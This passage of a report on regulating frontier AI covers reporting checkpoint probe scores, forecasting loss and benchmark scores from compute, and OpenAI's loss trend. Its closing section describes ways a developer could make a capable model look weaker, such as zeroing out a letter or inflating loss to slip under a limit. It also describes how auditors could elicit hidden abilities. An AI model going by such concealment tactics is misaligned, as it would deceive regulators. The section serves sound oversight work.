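Each probe also needs enough questions. When a model gets about half the answers right, the standard error of its score is √(0.25/N) for N questions, or 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 questions. Two checkpoints would then have to differ by about 4.5 points for a reader to be confident that one was better. With 7,000 questions, 1.7 points would be enough. Ettinger and colleagues measured noise directly by scoring the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier model with 13 billion parameters, because those checkpoints should all have been about equally good. They then replaced their 1,000-question samples with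 full test sets where they could. They also dropped BoolQ, because models tended to swing between answering mostly yes and mostly no.

They kept four benchmarks aside and ran them only after release, so no training decision could depend on them. Evaluators could similarly hold back some probes, since a developer that sees its probe scores throughout a run will be tempted to adjust training to raise them.

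### Public models as reference checkpoints

A declared score of 42% means little without a reference checkpoint to compare it with. A reference checkpoint is a saved model with known compute that anyone can download and score on the same probes.

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) presents 16 models designed for studying how language models change during training. They form two sets, each with the same eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. One set was trained on The Pile and the other on a copy with near-duplicates removed. Every model in a set was trained on the same text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens. The team saved 154 checkpoints of each model: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one after every thousand steps. The closely spaced early checkpoints capture the fast learning at the start. Earlier public series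 offered far fewer checkpoints. Meta's OPT, for example, had as few as two for some models.

The Olmo 3 models have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Ettinger and colleagues released the training data, the code and every intermediate checkpoint, including those from the later stages that turned the base models into assistants and reasoning models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous generation, names several other fully open projects, including Amber, MAP-Neo and SmolLM.

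Researchers don't need to evaluate every checkpoint. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27 of the 154 Pythia checkpoints and 21 from the first stage of Olmo 3, with extra ones toward the end of each Olmo 3 stage.

By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 2 × 10^22 operations for the largest Pythia model and about 10^24 for the larger Olmo 3 base model. The Olmo figure is almost exactly the lowest mark suggested above. Neither series reaches 10^25 or 10^26, so the references for those marks would have to be finished public models or a developer's own older checkpoints.

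Reference models also help detect differences in testing. If a developer reports 48% for Olmo 3 and an evaluator gets 41% on the same probe, they are using different prompts or marking rules, because the model is identical. They can fix this before comparing secret models.

### Why checkpoints understate the finished model

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters. Developers usually start with a high rate and lower it toward the end. A high rate makes learning fast but keeps the parameters fluctuating around good values. As the rate falls, the fluctuations shrink and the loss often drops noticeably. A checkpoint from the middle of a run has not yet had this drop, so its loss is often higher than that of a finished model trained with the same compute.

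A mid-run checkpoint also comes from a model that is too large for the compute used so far. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, a developer would use 10^24 operations to train a 91-billion-parameter model on 1.8 trillion tokens. A trillion-parameter model has trained on only 0.17 trillion tokens when it reaches 10^24 operations. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that Pythia models of different sizes tended to develop an ability after the same number of tokens. Larger models use more operations per token, so they tend to need more compute to develop the same ability.

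The table applies both effects to a hypothetical run of 10^26 operations. The model uses a trillion parameters per token, and the learning rate falls smoothly to a tenth of its peak, much like the schedule for the larger Olmo 3 model.

| Compute so far | Learning rate, as a share of its peak | Tokens read | Parameters of a model sized for this compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 100% | 0.17 trillion | 91 billion |
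| 3 × 10^24 | 100% | 0.5 trillion | 158 billion |
| 10^25 | 98% | 1.7 trillion | 289 billion |
| 3 × 10^25 | 81% | 5 trillion | 500 billion |
| 10^26 | 10% | 16.7 trillion | 913 billion |

At every checkpoint but the last, the learning rate is still high and the model is too large for the compute it has received. A curve through the early scores will therefore tend to predict too low a final score, which is a more dangerous error for a regulator than predicting too high a score. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) found in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that a simple power law describes how benchmark accuracy changes with the training budget. But the law holds for models with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, and that ratio rises a hundredfold between the first and last rows of the table.

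There are three ways to correct for this:

- The developer can copy the checkpoint, train the copy a little longer while lowering the learning rate, and test the copy. If this takes 10% extra compute at each of 10^24 and 10^25, it adds about 1% to the cost of a 10^26 run. The model is still too large for its compute.
- The developer can train separate, smaller models at the lower marks with the same recipe. This corrects both problems but adds about 11%, unless the developer has already trained such models to plan the main run.
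- The reader can compare each checkpoint only with the checkpoint from the same fraction of the developer's previous run. This costs nothing, and both scores should be too low by a similar amount if the schedules are alike.

A single checkpoint can also give a misleading result. Training runs often have sudden spikes in loss, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, and a checkpoint saved during a spike looks worse than its neighbours. Averaging the scores of three checkpoints saved close together would reduce this risk.

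Testing only at compute marks also misses changes of training stage. After the main pretraining, the Olmo teams add a short stage called midtraining, which uses text rich in mathematics, code and question-answering to fill gaps in the model's skills. For the larger Olmo 3 model, midtraining covered 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the total. Ettinger and colleagues kept exercise-style data out of the main stage partly because it has an outsized effect on test scores. A probe score could therefore rise sharply between two checkpoints with almost equal compute, so the developer should test the model at the end of each stage as well as at the compute marks.

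Post-training widens the gap further. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo et al., 2026) introduces a test of 7,000 how-to tasks, in which a model writes the steps and a second model checks them for any mistake that would prevent success. The researchers gave several checkpoints of the smaller Olmo 3 model the same post-training. Reinforcement learning added 3.6 points to the score of a checkpoint from 10% of the way through pretraining, but 20.3 points to the score of the finished base model. If a regulator measured the gain from reinforcement learning on an early checkpoint and added it to the forecast for the finished model, the resulting estimate would be far too low.

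### Probes that are too hard or too easy

If three checkpoints score 25%, 26% and 61% on a test with four options per question, the first two scores show only that the model was guessing. If they score 93%, 95% and 95% on a test that is too easy, the scores may fall short of 100% only because of errors in the answer key. Few tests avoid both problems across the whole range from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP.

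Ettinger and colleagues mapped this range with open models trained with between 10^18 and 10^25 operations. Small models guessed at random on many mathematics, code and multiple-choice tests, so the team measured how well they predicted the correct answer, in bits per byte. This measure improves even while a model is still getting the questions wrong. For larger models, the team used the ordinary scores. A probe set could include both measures at every mark, so that at least one of them is changing.

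A test with a wide range is even better. Chang and colleagues found that a model with 1 billion parameters began to score above a trivial level on their how-to probe after only about 10^21 training operations, and the probe still distinguished between the leading models of early 2026.

Researchers disagree about how predictable a jump is. Ruan and colleagues argue that abilities seem to appear suddenly when there are only about five models to plot. With dozens, they saw a steep but smooth S-shaped curve, and could often use models barely above chance to forecast where it would rise. Du and colleagues found loss thresholds that remained even when they used smoother measures. The two findings may be compatible, because the forecasts needed either some models slightly above chance or easier tests on which scores rise earlier. If every checkpoint so far scores at chance on the hard probe, there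 is no trend in those scores to extrapolate, and a forecast has to rely on easier probes.

Some changes also happen only in larger models. Biderman and colleagues found that, after about 45% of training, Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on questions whose terms were common in the training text. Smaller models mostly did not show this pattern. A reference series of models that are too small may therefore miss changes that happen in a larger model.

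### Methods that help only at scale

Some algorithms help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A design that uses only part of the model for each token might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A reader who compared two developers only at a low level of training compute could wrongly conclude that their methods worked equally well for the finished models.

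The size of the effect depends on how much compute the new methods use. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains its best model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The older methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. If the company instead runs the new methods at 10^25, the old ones need only 2.5 × 10^25 to match, a gain of 2.5 times. Both figures are correct, but the larger one measures the gain in the newer, bigger run, and the smaller one measures the gain without the extra compute.

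Davidson expects the difference to be small when companies measure every few months, because compute does not grow much in that time. This means that a declaration would compare models at the highest mark both have reached, and that a curve through the early marks can bend upward when a method starts to help. Forecasts across generations remain uncertain even with checkpoint curves. For example, OpenAI's loss trend held for more than three years before it suddenly became seven times steeper.

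### Runs that start from an older model

Reporting results at compute marks assumes that a run starts from scratch, but developers can build on models they already have. After releasing Olmo 3, the Allen Institute continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips and released the result as Olmo 3.1. Midtraining for the larger Olmo 3 model consisted of two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each, which the team then merged into one model.

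Suppose a developer takes an old model that used 3 × 10^25 operations and trains it for another 7 × 10^25. If it counts only the new training, its "10^24 checkpoint" will have used 3.1 × 10^25 operations and will look much more efficient than it is. If it counts all the training, the finished model is at 10^26, but the new run has no checkpoints at 10^24 or 10^25. The developer should count all the training, name the older model, and use that model's checkpoints for 10^24 and 10^25. For a merged model, it should count the compute of every run that went into it.

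Generating training data with other models also uses compute. In the comparison by Ruan and colleagues, Microsoft's Phi models were far more capable than their compute suggested, probably because other models had written much of their training text and the count left out the compute used to write it. Developers should disclose when they train a model on a stronger model's output, or readers will wrongly attribute the new model's ability to efficient training.

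### Probes or loss

Probes detect the gains from reinforcement learning, which loss misses. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Probes can also rank checkpoints differently from loss during pretraining. Chang and colleagues ranked nine checkpoints from each of five Olmo runs by their how-to score and by their loss on the reference answers. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.97 for a model with 1 billion parameters, but 0.48 and 0.23 for the two with 32 billion. These figures are rough because each run had only nine checkpoints, and the loss was on the answers rather than on general text. They are still a reason not to rely on loss alone for larger models.

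Loss has the advantage of improving steadily. It has no chance level and is far from its floor, so it can show progress between two checkpoints even when probe scores don't change. It is most useful early in a run, when many probes are still at chance.

Measuring loss and running a probe set both take little compute compared with training. A probe set of 10,000 questions, at 500 tokens each, takes a trillion-parameter model about 10^19 operations, five times as many as measuring loss on a million tokens. If the model reasons for 20,000 tokens before each answer, the total rises to 4 × 10^20 operations, which is still only four millionths of a 10^26-operation training run. Marking written answers also costs little. Chang and colleagues paid about $15 for GPT-5 to mark 7,000 answers, then trained a small open model that agreed with the majority of human markers 80.5% of the time. The larger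 expenses are staff time, the extra training that makes early checkpoints comparable, and long agent tasks, which need working software environments.

Secrecy is a stronger objection to reporting checkpoint results than to reporting a finished model's results. Developers already publish benchmark scores when they release a model, so a finished model's probe scores reveal little. Scores from a run in progress alert competitors to an unreleased model, and a full curve also shows how much its recipe gains from more compute. Pachocki hesitated to publish even the loss of OpenAI's base models. Developers would probably accept a checkpoint declaration more readily if it went to a regulator in confidence and became public only after the model's release.

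Probe scores are easier to compare between developers in one respect, because whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on the model's tokenizer. They still depend on the prompt, the number of worked examples and the marking rules, and a developer can train toward them. Leaked test material can distort both loss and probe scores, but not equally. Chang and colleagues trained Olmo models repeatedly on the web pages behind some of the how-to tasks during midtraining. After ten repetitions, the 7-billion-parameter model's perplexity on those pages had fallen from 10.4 to 1.4, a drop in loss of about 2.0. Its how-to score rose by at most 3.3 points, regardless of the number of repetitions. A probe that asks the model to write out a working procedure therefore seems much harder to inflate by memorising text than loss is. Multiple-choice probes lack this protection, because a model trained on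 the questions and their answers needs to memorise only a letter for each.

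## Forecasting ability from the declared figures

A regulator who knows how much compute a developer plans to use can forecast how well the finished model will score on tests. Forecasters usually predict the model's loss from its compute, then predict its test scores from that loss. They fit both steps to much smaller and cheaper models.

Forecasting loss from compute, and then test scores from loss, is easier than forecasting scores directly because loss falls smoothly as compute grows, while a test score may stay at chance for a long time before climbing and then leveling off near 100%. The regulator can also check the loss forecast as soon as the developer declares the base model's loss, before anyone has run the tests.

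### From compute to loss

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters on three public corpora. They fitted this formula to the losses:

loss = E + (a × M^η + b × M^−η) × C^−η

C is the number of training operations, and M is the number of training tokens per parameter. E is the entropy floor, the lowest loss any model could reach on the text. Everything after E is the gap between the model's loss and that floor. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gap by 10^−η, so if η is 0.15, the gap shrinks by 29%. The researchers find E, a, b and η by fitting the formula to measured losses.

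The formula includes M because the same compute can train a smaller model on more text or a larger model on less. The usual rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per parameter, gave close to the lowest loss. Developers often train on far more because a smaller model is cheaper to run, and Meta trained Llama 2 7B on about 290 tokens per parameter. If 20 is the best ratio and η is 0.15, a model trained on 320 tokens per parameter has a gap about 9% wider than the best model for the same compute. A regulator who knows the compute but not the parameter count would predict a slightly lower loss than such a model has.

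To test the formula, Gadre and colleagues fitted it to five small models that together took 2.4 × 10^19 operations to train, then predicted the losses of two much larger ones. One had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 900 billion tokens, which took over 300 times as much compute as all five small models combined. The other had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 138 billion tokens. Both predictions were within 0.7% of the measured loss.

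The formula became unreliable for models that had read only 5 tokens per parameter. This is a problem for forecasting from checkpoints, because a trillion-parameter model has read only 0.17 tokens per parameter when it reaches 10^24 operations. A developer forecasting a large run should therefore fit the formula to separate, smaller models that have finished training. For models trained on C4, which consists of English web pages, the formula also often predicted loss on code badly, though it worked well on German text.

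To get this accuracy, the researchers trained 435 small models to find good settings, and dropped a group that fell off the trend. An outsider can't do this for a frontier developer's secret training recipe, so a regulator would need the developer to declare the losses of its own small trial models.

### From loss to test scores

For the second step, Gadre and colleagues fitted the average error rate on a set of tests:

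error = ε − k × e^(−γ × loss)

ε is the error rate of a very weak model, and k and γ determine how quickly errors fall as the loss improves. A simple case shows where the exponential comes from. Suppose a question has a ten-token answer and a model's average loss on those tokens is 0.20. The model then gives the whole answer a probability of e^(−10 × 0.20), or 14%. If the loss falls to 0.15, the probability rises to 22%. In this case ε and k are both 1 and γ is the length of the answer. A set of real tests has no single answer length, so the researchers fit all three numbers.

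They started with 46 tests and kept the 17 on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points or more above chance. Using models that took a twentieth of the compute, they predicted the average error rate of the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on RedPajama to within 0.05% of its true value. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the prediction was within 3.6%.

The 0.05% error on RedPajama is probably partly luck. For a model of the same size trained on another corpus, RefinedWeb, the prediction was off by 2.94%. When the researchers removed the largest model from the RedPajama fit, the error rose to 10.64%. The second step therefore needs larger trial models than the first.

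Single tests were much harder to predict than the average. The table shows how far off the predictions were for the three models with 6.9 billion parameters, as a percentage of the true error rate.

| Training corpus | Average of 17 tests | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.1% | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.9% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% |

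A regulator can use such a forecast to judge a model's general ability, but it is a poor guide to whether the model will have a particular dangerous skill. Lourie and colleagues found the same weakness when they looked at individual tests.

Ability is hard to forecast from loss partly because loss depends on confidence as well as correctness. Suppose model A always ranks the right answer first but gives it a probability of only 45%. Its loss on the answers is 0.80, and it gets every question right. Model B gives the right answer a probability of 90% on eight questions out of ten and 20% on the other two, where it ranks a wrong answer first. Its loss is 0.41, about half of A's, but it gets only 80% of the questions right.

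Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tried to predict results on individual tests more accurately. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained for four different lengths. Training the ladder took 5.2 × 10^21 operations, less than 1% of the compute used for the two models they wanted to predict, which were versions of OLMo 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, trained on about 4 trillion and 5 trillion tokens.

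Their first step predicts a model's loss on the correct answers to a test, in bits per byte, from its parameter count N and the number of training tokens D:

answer loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

The second step turns this loss L into a score with an S-shaped curve, which can represent both guessing at the start and levelling off at the end:

score = a / (1 + e^(−k × (L − L₀))) + b

They fitted the curve to about 1,400 checkpoints from the ladder. Because the small models were too weak to show where the curve ends, they added an artificial point with a loss of zero and a score of 100%.

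On four of the eight tests (MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa), both predictions were within 2 points of the actual score. The average error over all eight was 3.8 points for the smaller model and 4.2 for the larger. Predicting scores directly from N and D, without the loss, gave an average error of more than 30 points, which is the best evidence that predicting the loss first helps.

The predictions were worst on the two ARC science tests, where they overestimated the loss and so gave scores that were too low. A regulator would rather they were too high. For the smaller model, using ordinary loss on C4 web text instead of the answer loss reduced the error on ARC-Challenge from 16.9% of the true score to 1.4%, but made the predictions for MMLU and HellaSwag worse. The improvement is encouraging for declarations, since a developer would declare its loss on general text and not on the answers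 to each test.

Bhagia and colleagues also found a way to tell in advance which forecasts to trust. They measured how much the loss on each test fluctuated over the last ten checkpoints of one of their largest ladder models. Tests whose loss fluctuated more tended to have less accurate score predictions (a correlation of 0.82). A developer could report these fluctuations along with its forecast.

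The same 16 models predicted the results of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model less accurately than those of the two smaller ones. Models show no ability on questions that ask for the letter of the right option until they have several billion parameters, so a ladder of smaller models is of little help in forecasting scores on these questions. At the same 1% ratio, a ladder for a run of 10^26 operations would take about 10^24 operations, roughly as many as it took to train the larger Olmo 3 base model.

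Loss is only one possible intermediate measure. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* predicts agent performance by first predicting a general score, either the main dimension shared by many benchmarks or a rating based on human preferences. It compares these two-step forecasts with one-step forecasts from compute or release date. Unlike the loss of a base model, a general score can include gains from post-training.

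### A worked example

All the constants in this example are invented. A developer has trained small models with 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 operations, all with the same number of tokens per parameter, and plans a run of 10^26. Its fitted formulas are:

loss = 1.50 + 0.80 × (C / 10^22)^−0.15

error = 0.75 − 15 × e^(−2 × loss)

The floor is 1.50, and 0.75 is the error rate of a model that guesses among four options.

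| Training compute | Gap to the floor | Loss | Test score | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 0.80 | 2.30 | 40% | Small model |
| 10^23 | 0.57 | 2.07 | 49% | Small model |
| 10^24 | 0.40 | 1.90 | 58% | Small model |
| 10^25 | 0.28 | 1.78 | 67% | Forecast |
| 10^26 | 0.20 | 1.70 | 75% | Forecast |

Each successive tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less (0.23 for the first, 0.08 for the last) but still adds 8 or 9 points to the score.

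An error in the loss forecast carries over into the score forecast. If the real loss at 10^26 were 0.7% below the forecast, the size of the errors Gadre and colleagues reported, the model would score 76% instead of the forecast 75%. If it were 0.10 below, the model would score 86%.

Suppose the developer finishes the run and declares a loss of 1.60, which is 0.10 above the floor instead of 0.20. By the first formula, the recipe used for the small models would have needed 10^28 operations to get that close, so the developer must have improved its methods by a factor of about 100 or made a mistake in the fit. The regulator can ask which, and can already raise the forecast from 75% to 86%. A declaration of compute alone would not have revealed the discrepancy.

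### OpenAI's curve

Outsiders can't repeat this exercise for OpenAI's models, because OpenAI has published their losses and dates but not their compute. Outsiders can only extend the trend in loss over time.

OpenAI has tracked the loss of its models privately since at least 2019, and has measured it on its own code since GPT-3.5, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and, more than a year later, about 0.904 for GPT-4o. On Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the losses of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 are also similar, and that steady improvement resumed only with GPT-5.3. The late-2026 models have losses below 0.8. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss reached about 0.76.

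Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to these losses, with a breakpoint in February 2026 where the lines meet. They found that the rate increased sevenfold, from 0.022 to 0.156 a year. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit, and the steeper line covers only models released over about nine months.

The break shows how badly a forecast based on dates can fail. At the old pace, the loss would have fallen by less than 0.02 between February and the release of GPT-6.2 in mid-November. At the new pace it fell by about 0.12, which would have taken five years on the old trend. A forecast made at the end of 2025 would therefore have been off by about 0.10. In the invented example, that is the difference in loss between a model that scores 75% and one that scores 86%.

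How to extend the curve depends on why it bent. If gw is right that the bend reflects two years of delayed research, the steep line includes a backlog that OpenAI can use only once, and the pace should slow. If OpenAI's research has become faster, the pace may last. The timing fits gw's explanation, since gw estimates that five or six months passed between the March 2026 model and GPT-6.2, and outsiders think the largest training runs take three or four. gw thinks METR's analysis was wrong to leave this explanation out.

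If OpenAI published the compute and parameter count of each base model, outsiders could better choose between these explanations, because they could separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods. The date each model finished pretraining would also help, since the chart uses release dates. If OpenAI built several releases on one base model, as the matching losses of GPT-4o and o1 suggest, the same loss appears at several dates and makes the old trend look flatter than the research progress behind it. Outsiders can't tell from the published losses how much of the bend comes from this.

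The second step, predicting ability from loss, is even harder at the frontier. Commenting on OpenAI's chart, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Forecasters have no scores for models with lower losses than today's, so they can't locate any ability thresholds there. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in AI training algorithms, like the one in mathematics, could come as early as 2027. No published curve links a particular loss to the ability to make such breakthroughs, so a regulator can't check the forecast against the declared figures.

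### The entropy floor

A smaller fall in loss may not mean that progress has slowed. If OpenAI's loss, which fell from 0.91 to 0.76, falls to 0.68 over the next year, the second fall will be only about half the size of the first but may represent the same amount of progress.

No model can predict everything in a codebase, since programmers choose names, numbers and the wording of comments partly at will. If 30% of the tokens were free choices with an average loss of 2.0, a perfect model that predicted all the others with certainty would still have a loss of 0.60. GPT-4's loss was 0.31 above that floor. A loss of 0.76 would be 0.16 above it and a loss of 0.68 would be 0.08 above it, so each fall roughly halves the gap.

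Under the formula from Gadre and colleagues, equal proportional falls in the gap require equal multiples of compute or efficiency. The table shows how much more effective compute each fall would need if η were 0.15, an invented value.

| Entropy floor | From 0.91 to 0.76 | From 0.76 to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 10 times | 5 times |
| 0.50 | 21 times | 12 times |
| 0.60 | 82 times | 102 times |
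| 0.65 | 309 times | about 5,800 times |

If the loss floor is 0.40, the second fall is clearly the easier one. If it is 0.65, the second fall is far harder than everything OpenAI has achieved since GPT-4. Nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's code, so the declared losses alone don't show how hard the second fall is.

A developer can estimate the floor only roughly from a fit, because several values for the floor fit the same data almost equally well. In the worked example, a formula with a floor of 1.40, a starting gap of 0.90 and an exponent of 0.127 matches all three small models to within about 0.005. It predicts a loss of 1.68 at 10^26 operations, compared with 1.70 for the original formula, a difference of 2 points in the score. At 10^28 operations, the two predictions differ by about 0.05. Uncertainty about the floor therefore has little effect on a forecast for the next model but a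 much larger effect on a forecast several models ahead.

The floor also limits how long OpenAI's loss can keep falling steeply. At a drop of 0.156 a year, a loss of 0.76 would reach 0.60 in about a year. If the floor is near 0.60, the curve has to flatten soon, however fast OpenAI's methods improve. A regulator who saw it flatten could easily conclude that progress had slowed, even if the gap between the loss and the floor was still shrinking by the same proportion each year.

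### Equal loss, unequal ability

Even a perfect forecast of loss leaves out what post-training adds. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve together with a capability index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. The Rupture Brief describes Kaplan's index as internal to Anthropic, so a point on it may not exactly equal a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the best-known index of this type.

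| Models with about the same loss | Index |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 127 |
| o1 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 140 |

The three OpenAI models have about the same loss, and so do the three Claude models, but losses can't be compared between the two companies. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with reinforcement learning to reason before they answer, which GPT-4o does not do. The best ECI score rises by about 16.6 points a year, so the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals about 16 months of frontier progress. A forecast based on loss would have given these two models about the same score. It would also have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3, because GPT-4.5 was larger and had a lower loss, although it was not trained to reason before answering.

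The smaller differences are less certain. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro an ECI of 154, with a margin of error from about 151.5 to 158.4. If Kaplan's index is about as uncertain, the 3-point difference between Claude 3.5 and 3.6 Sonnet could be noise, but the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 could not. An index point may also represent a larger improvement at one level than at another, because the units depend on how the index's designers combine the benchmarks.

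The same gap between loss and ability appears across the whole industry. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two years before, with the change around April 2024. Epoch AI added an earlier result for GPT-3.5 to extend the ECI series back to March 2022. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, also began to grow 40% faster in October 2024.

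OpenAI's training loss barely changed in 2024. Model ability began improving faster almost two years before loss did. According to Epoch AI, the acceleration in ability roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. A regulator who had watched only OpenAI's loss would have missed that acceleration.

### How much models improve at a fixed loss

Ivanov measured how fast models improve without any change in loss. He started with every open-weight reasoning model that had both an ECI score and an available base model, and dropped only DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for his machine. This left 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured the loss of each base model, corrected for its tokenizer, on text from after all the models' training cutoffs. He then fitted a formula of this form:

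ECI = constant − b × loss + c × release date

The fit explains 90% of the variation in ECI between the models (R² = 0.90). The coefficient c is the number of points a model gains from being released a year later than another model with the same loss. Ivanov found it to be 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0).

For comparison, he applied Epoch AI's method for measuring frontier trends to open-weight models of the reasoning era and found the best score rose by 13.3 points a year (90% confidence interval 11.6 to 14.9). Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52%, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. So about half the yearly progress of the best open models would have happened even if their base models had stopped improving at predicting text.

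Simple changes to the method, including the choice of text, made little difference. More drastic changes, such as using models from only one company, could change the estimate more, but 52% was always within the margin of error.

At 6.9 points a year, the gain over two years is 13.8 points, with a range from 9.6 to 18.0. Suppose a regulator has a reference model from January 2026 with an ECI of 140 (an invented figure), and a developer releases a model in January 2028 with the same loss in bits per byte. The regulator should expect the new model to have an ECI of about 154. Ivanov's interval gives a range of 150 to 158, before allowing for the scatter of individual models around the fitted line. This 13.8-point gain is slightly more than a year of progress at the open-weight frontier, so forecasters should include the release date or compare the new model only with recent ones.

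The date stands for everything that raises the score without lowering the loss, including better reinforcement learning, longer reasoning before answering, and perhaps training data that resembles the benchmarks. These don't all matter equally to a regulator, and 19 models are too few to separate their effects. The models span only 18 months, so a two-year forecast already goes a little beyond the data.

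Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading closed models, and the index scores in Kaplan's post are a reason for caution. OpenAI gained 22 points at the same loss in the 11 months between GPT-4o (May 2024) and o3 (April 2025). Anthropic gained 10 points in the 8 months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both rates are more than twice Ivanov's. Kaplan may have picked these models because they show the effect clearly, and OpenAI's gain includes the one-off switch to reasoning models, which every model in Ivanov's sample had already made. Ivanov's figure of 6.9 points a year measures steady improvement within one way of training models, so it doesn't account for another change that large, or for a limit on loss that pushed developers to put more effort into post-training.

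## Checking that declared figures are true

A developer might declare a loss below the true value to impress investors and customers, or above it to avoid triggering a limit or to hide a lead over competitors.

An inspector can easily catch a developer that declares too low a loss. Suppose a developer declares a loss of 0.70, but the inspector runs the model on a large sample of new text of the same kind and measures 0.76. The developer can't fake a low loss on text the model hasn't seen, so it has no good explanation for the gap. Training on the held-out text would have lowered the declared figure, but not the loss on new text.

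The second lie is easier to tell and much harder to catch, because any model can do worse than its best. A measured loss of 0.76 proves that the model can predict the text at least that well, but not that the same model couldn't reach 0.66 after slightly different training. At OpenAI's pace since early 2026, that difference would amount to nearly eight months of hidden progress.

### Making a good model look bad

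Larsen and colleagues, at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, illustrate the problem with an extremely capable model that never outputs the letter Z, which a developer could surely build. The model gives every token containing a Z zero probability. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single Z in the held-out text makes the loss and the perplexity infinite, even though the model can still do nearly everything else. An auditor would notice this trick at once, but Larsen and colleagues think there are probably subtler ones.

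According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), Kaplan also worries that a company could avoid a limit, with almost no downside, by changing its training so that the loss gets worse while the model stays just as strong.

Larsen and colleagues think regulators will need competent technical auditors unless they simply trust the companies. The auditors would read the pretraining code and datasets, looking for anything that raises the loss for no good reason. They might also run an extra training pass to bring out abilities the developer has deliberately hidden, a process researchers call elicitation. For the model without a Z, a short pass on ordinary text would probably be enough.

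The extra training pass needs a baseline, because a little training on text like the held-out set lowers any model's loss. An auditor could give the same pass to an open model that nobody had a reason to weaken. If the open model's loss falls by 0.01 and the declared model's falls by 0.12, the auditor has reason to ask the developer to explain the difference.

Auditors may also struggle to say what counts as cheating. A company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once or fill gaps in text, which could raise its next-token loss. It might also change its tokenizer in strange ways, although measuring loss in bits per byte would correct for much of that. Larsen and colleagues mention training data that raises the loss in a way that elicitation can't easily undo. An auditor who found such data would have to judge why the company had included it.

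### Comparing the declared figures with one another

The easiest checks require no access to the model. One is to compare the compute declared for a run with what the developer's chips could have performed in that time. If the chips could have performed 10^26 operations but the developer declares only 3 × 10^25 for its one large run, it should be able to say what else the chips did.

The records behind the compute breakdown that Dean and Larsen propose would help to check whether declared figures are true. The company would log the chip type and time for every job, along with the code and datasets for research jobs, and a third-party auditor would verify the published totals. Dean and Larsen think this basic version could not withstand a company determined to cheat. They estimate that with extra measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if the company tried to cheat. They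 still worry about executives who lie and about conspiracies that the company's leaders don't know of.

If auditors could count a single run's compute to within 6%, the remaining error would hardly affect the loss they should expect. With the invented exponent of 0.15 from the forecasting example, a 6% error would change the gap between the loss and its floor by less than 1%.

The declared losses should also fit the declared compute. In the same example, a run of 10^26 operations should reach a loss of 1.70. A developer that declares 1.78, the loss expected from a tenth of the compute, either had a bad run or gave a false figure.

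This check can't detect a constant added to every declared loss. If a developer adds 0.08 to each one, from its smallest trial model to its largest, the fitted curve keeps its shape and the estimated floor rises by 0.08. Nobody knows the true floor, so the higher estimate doesn't look wrong.

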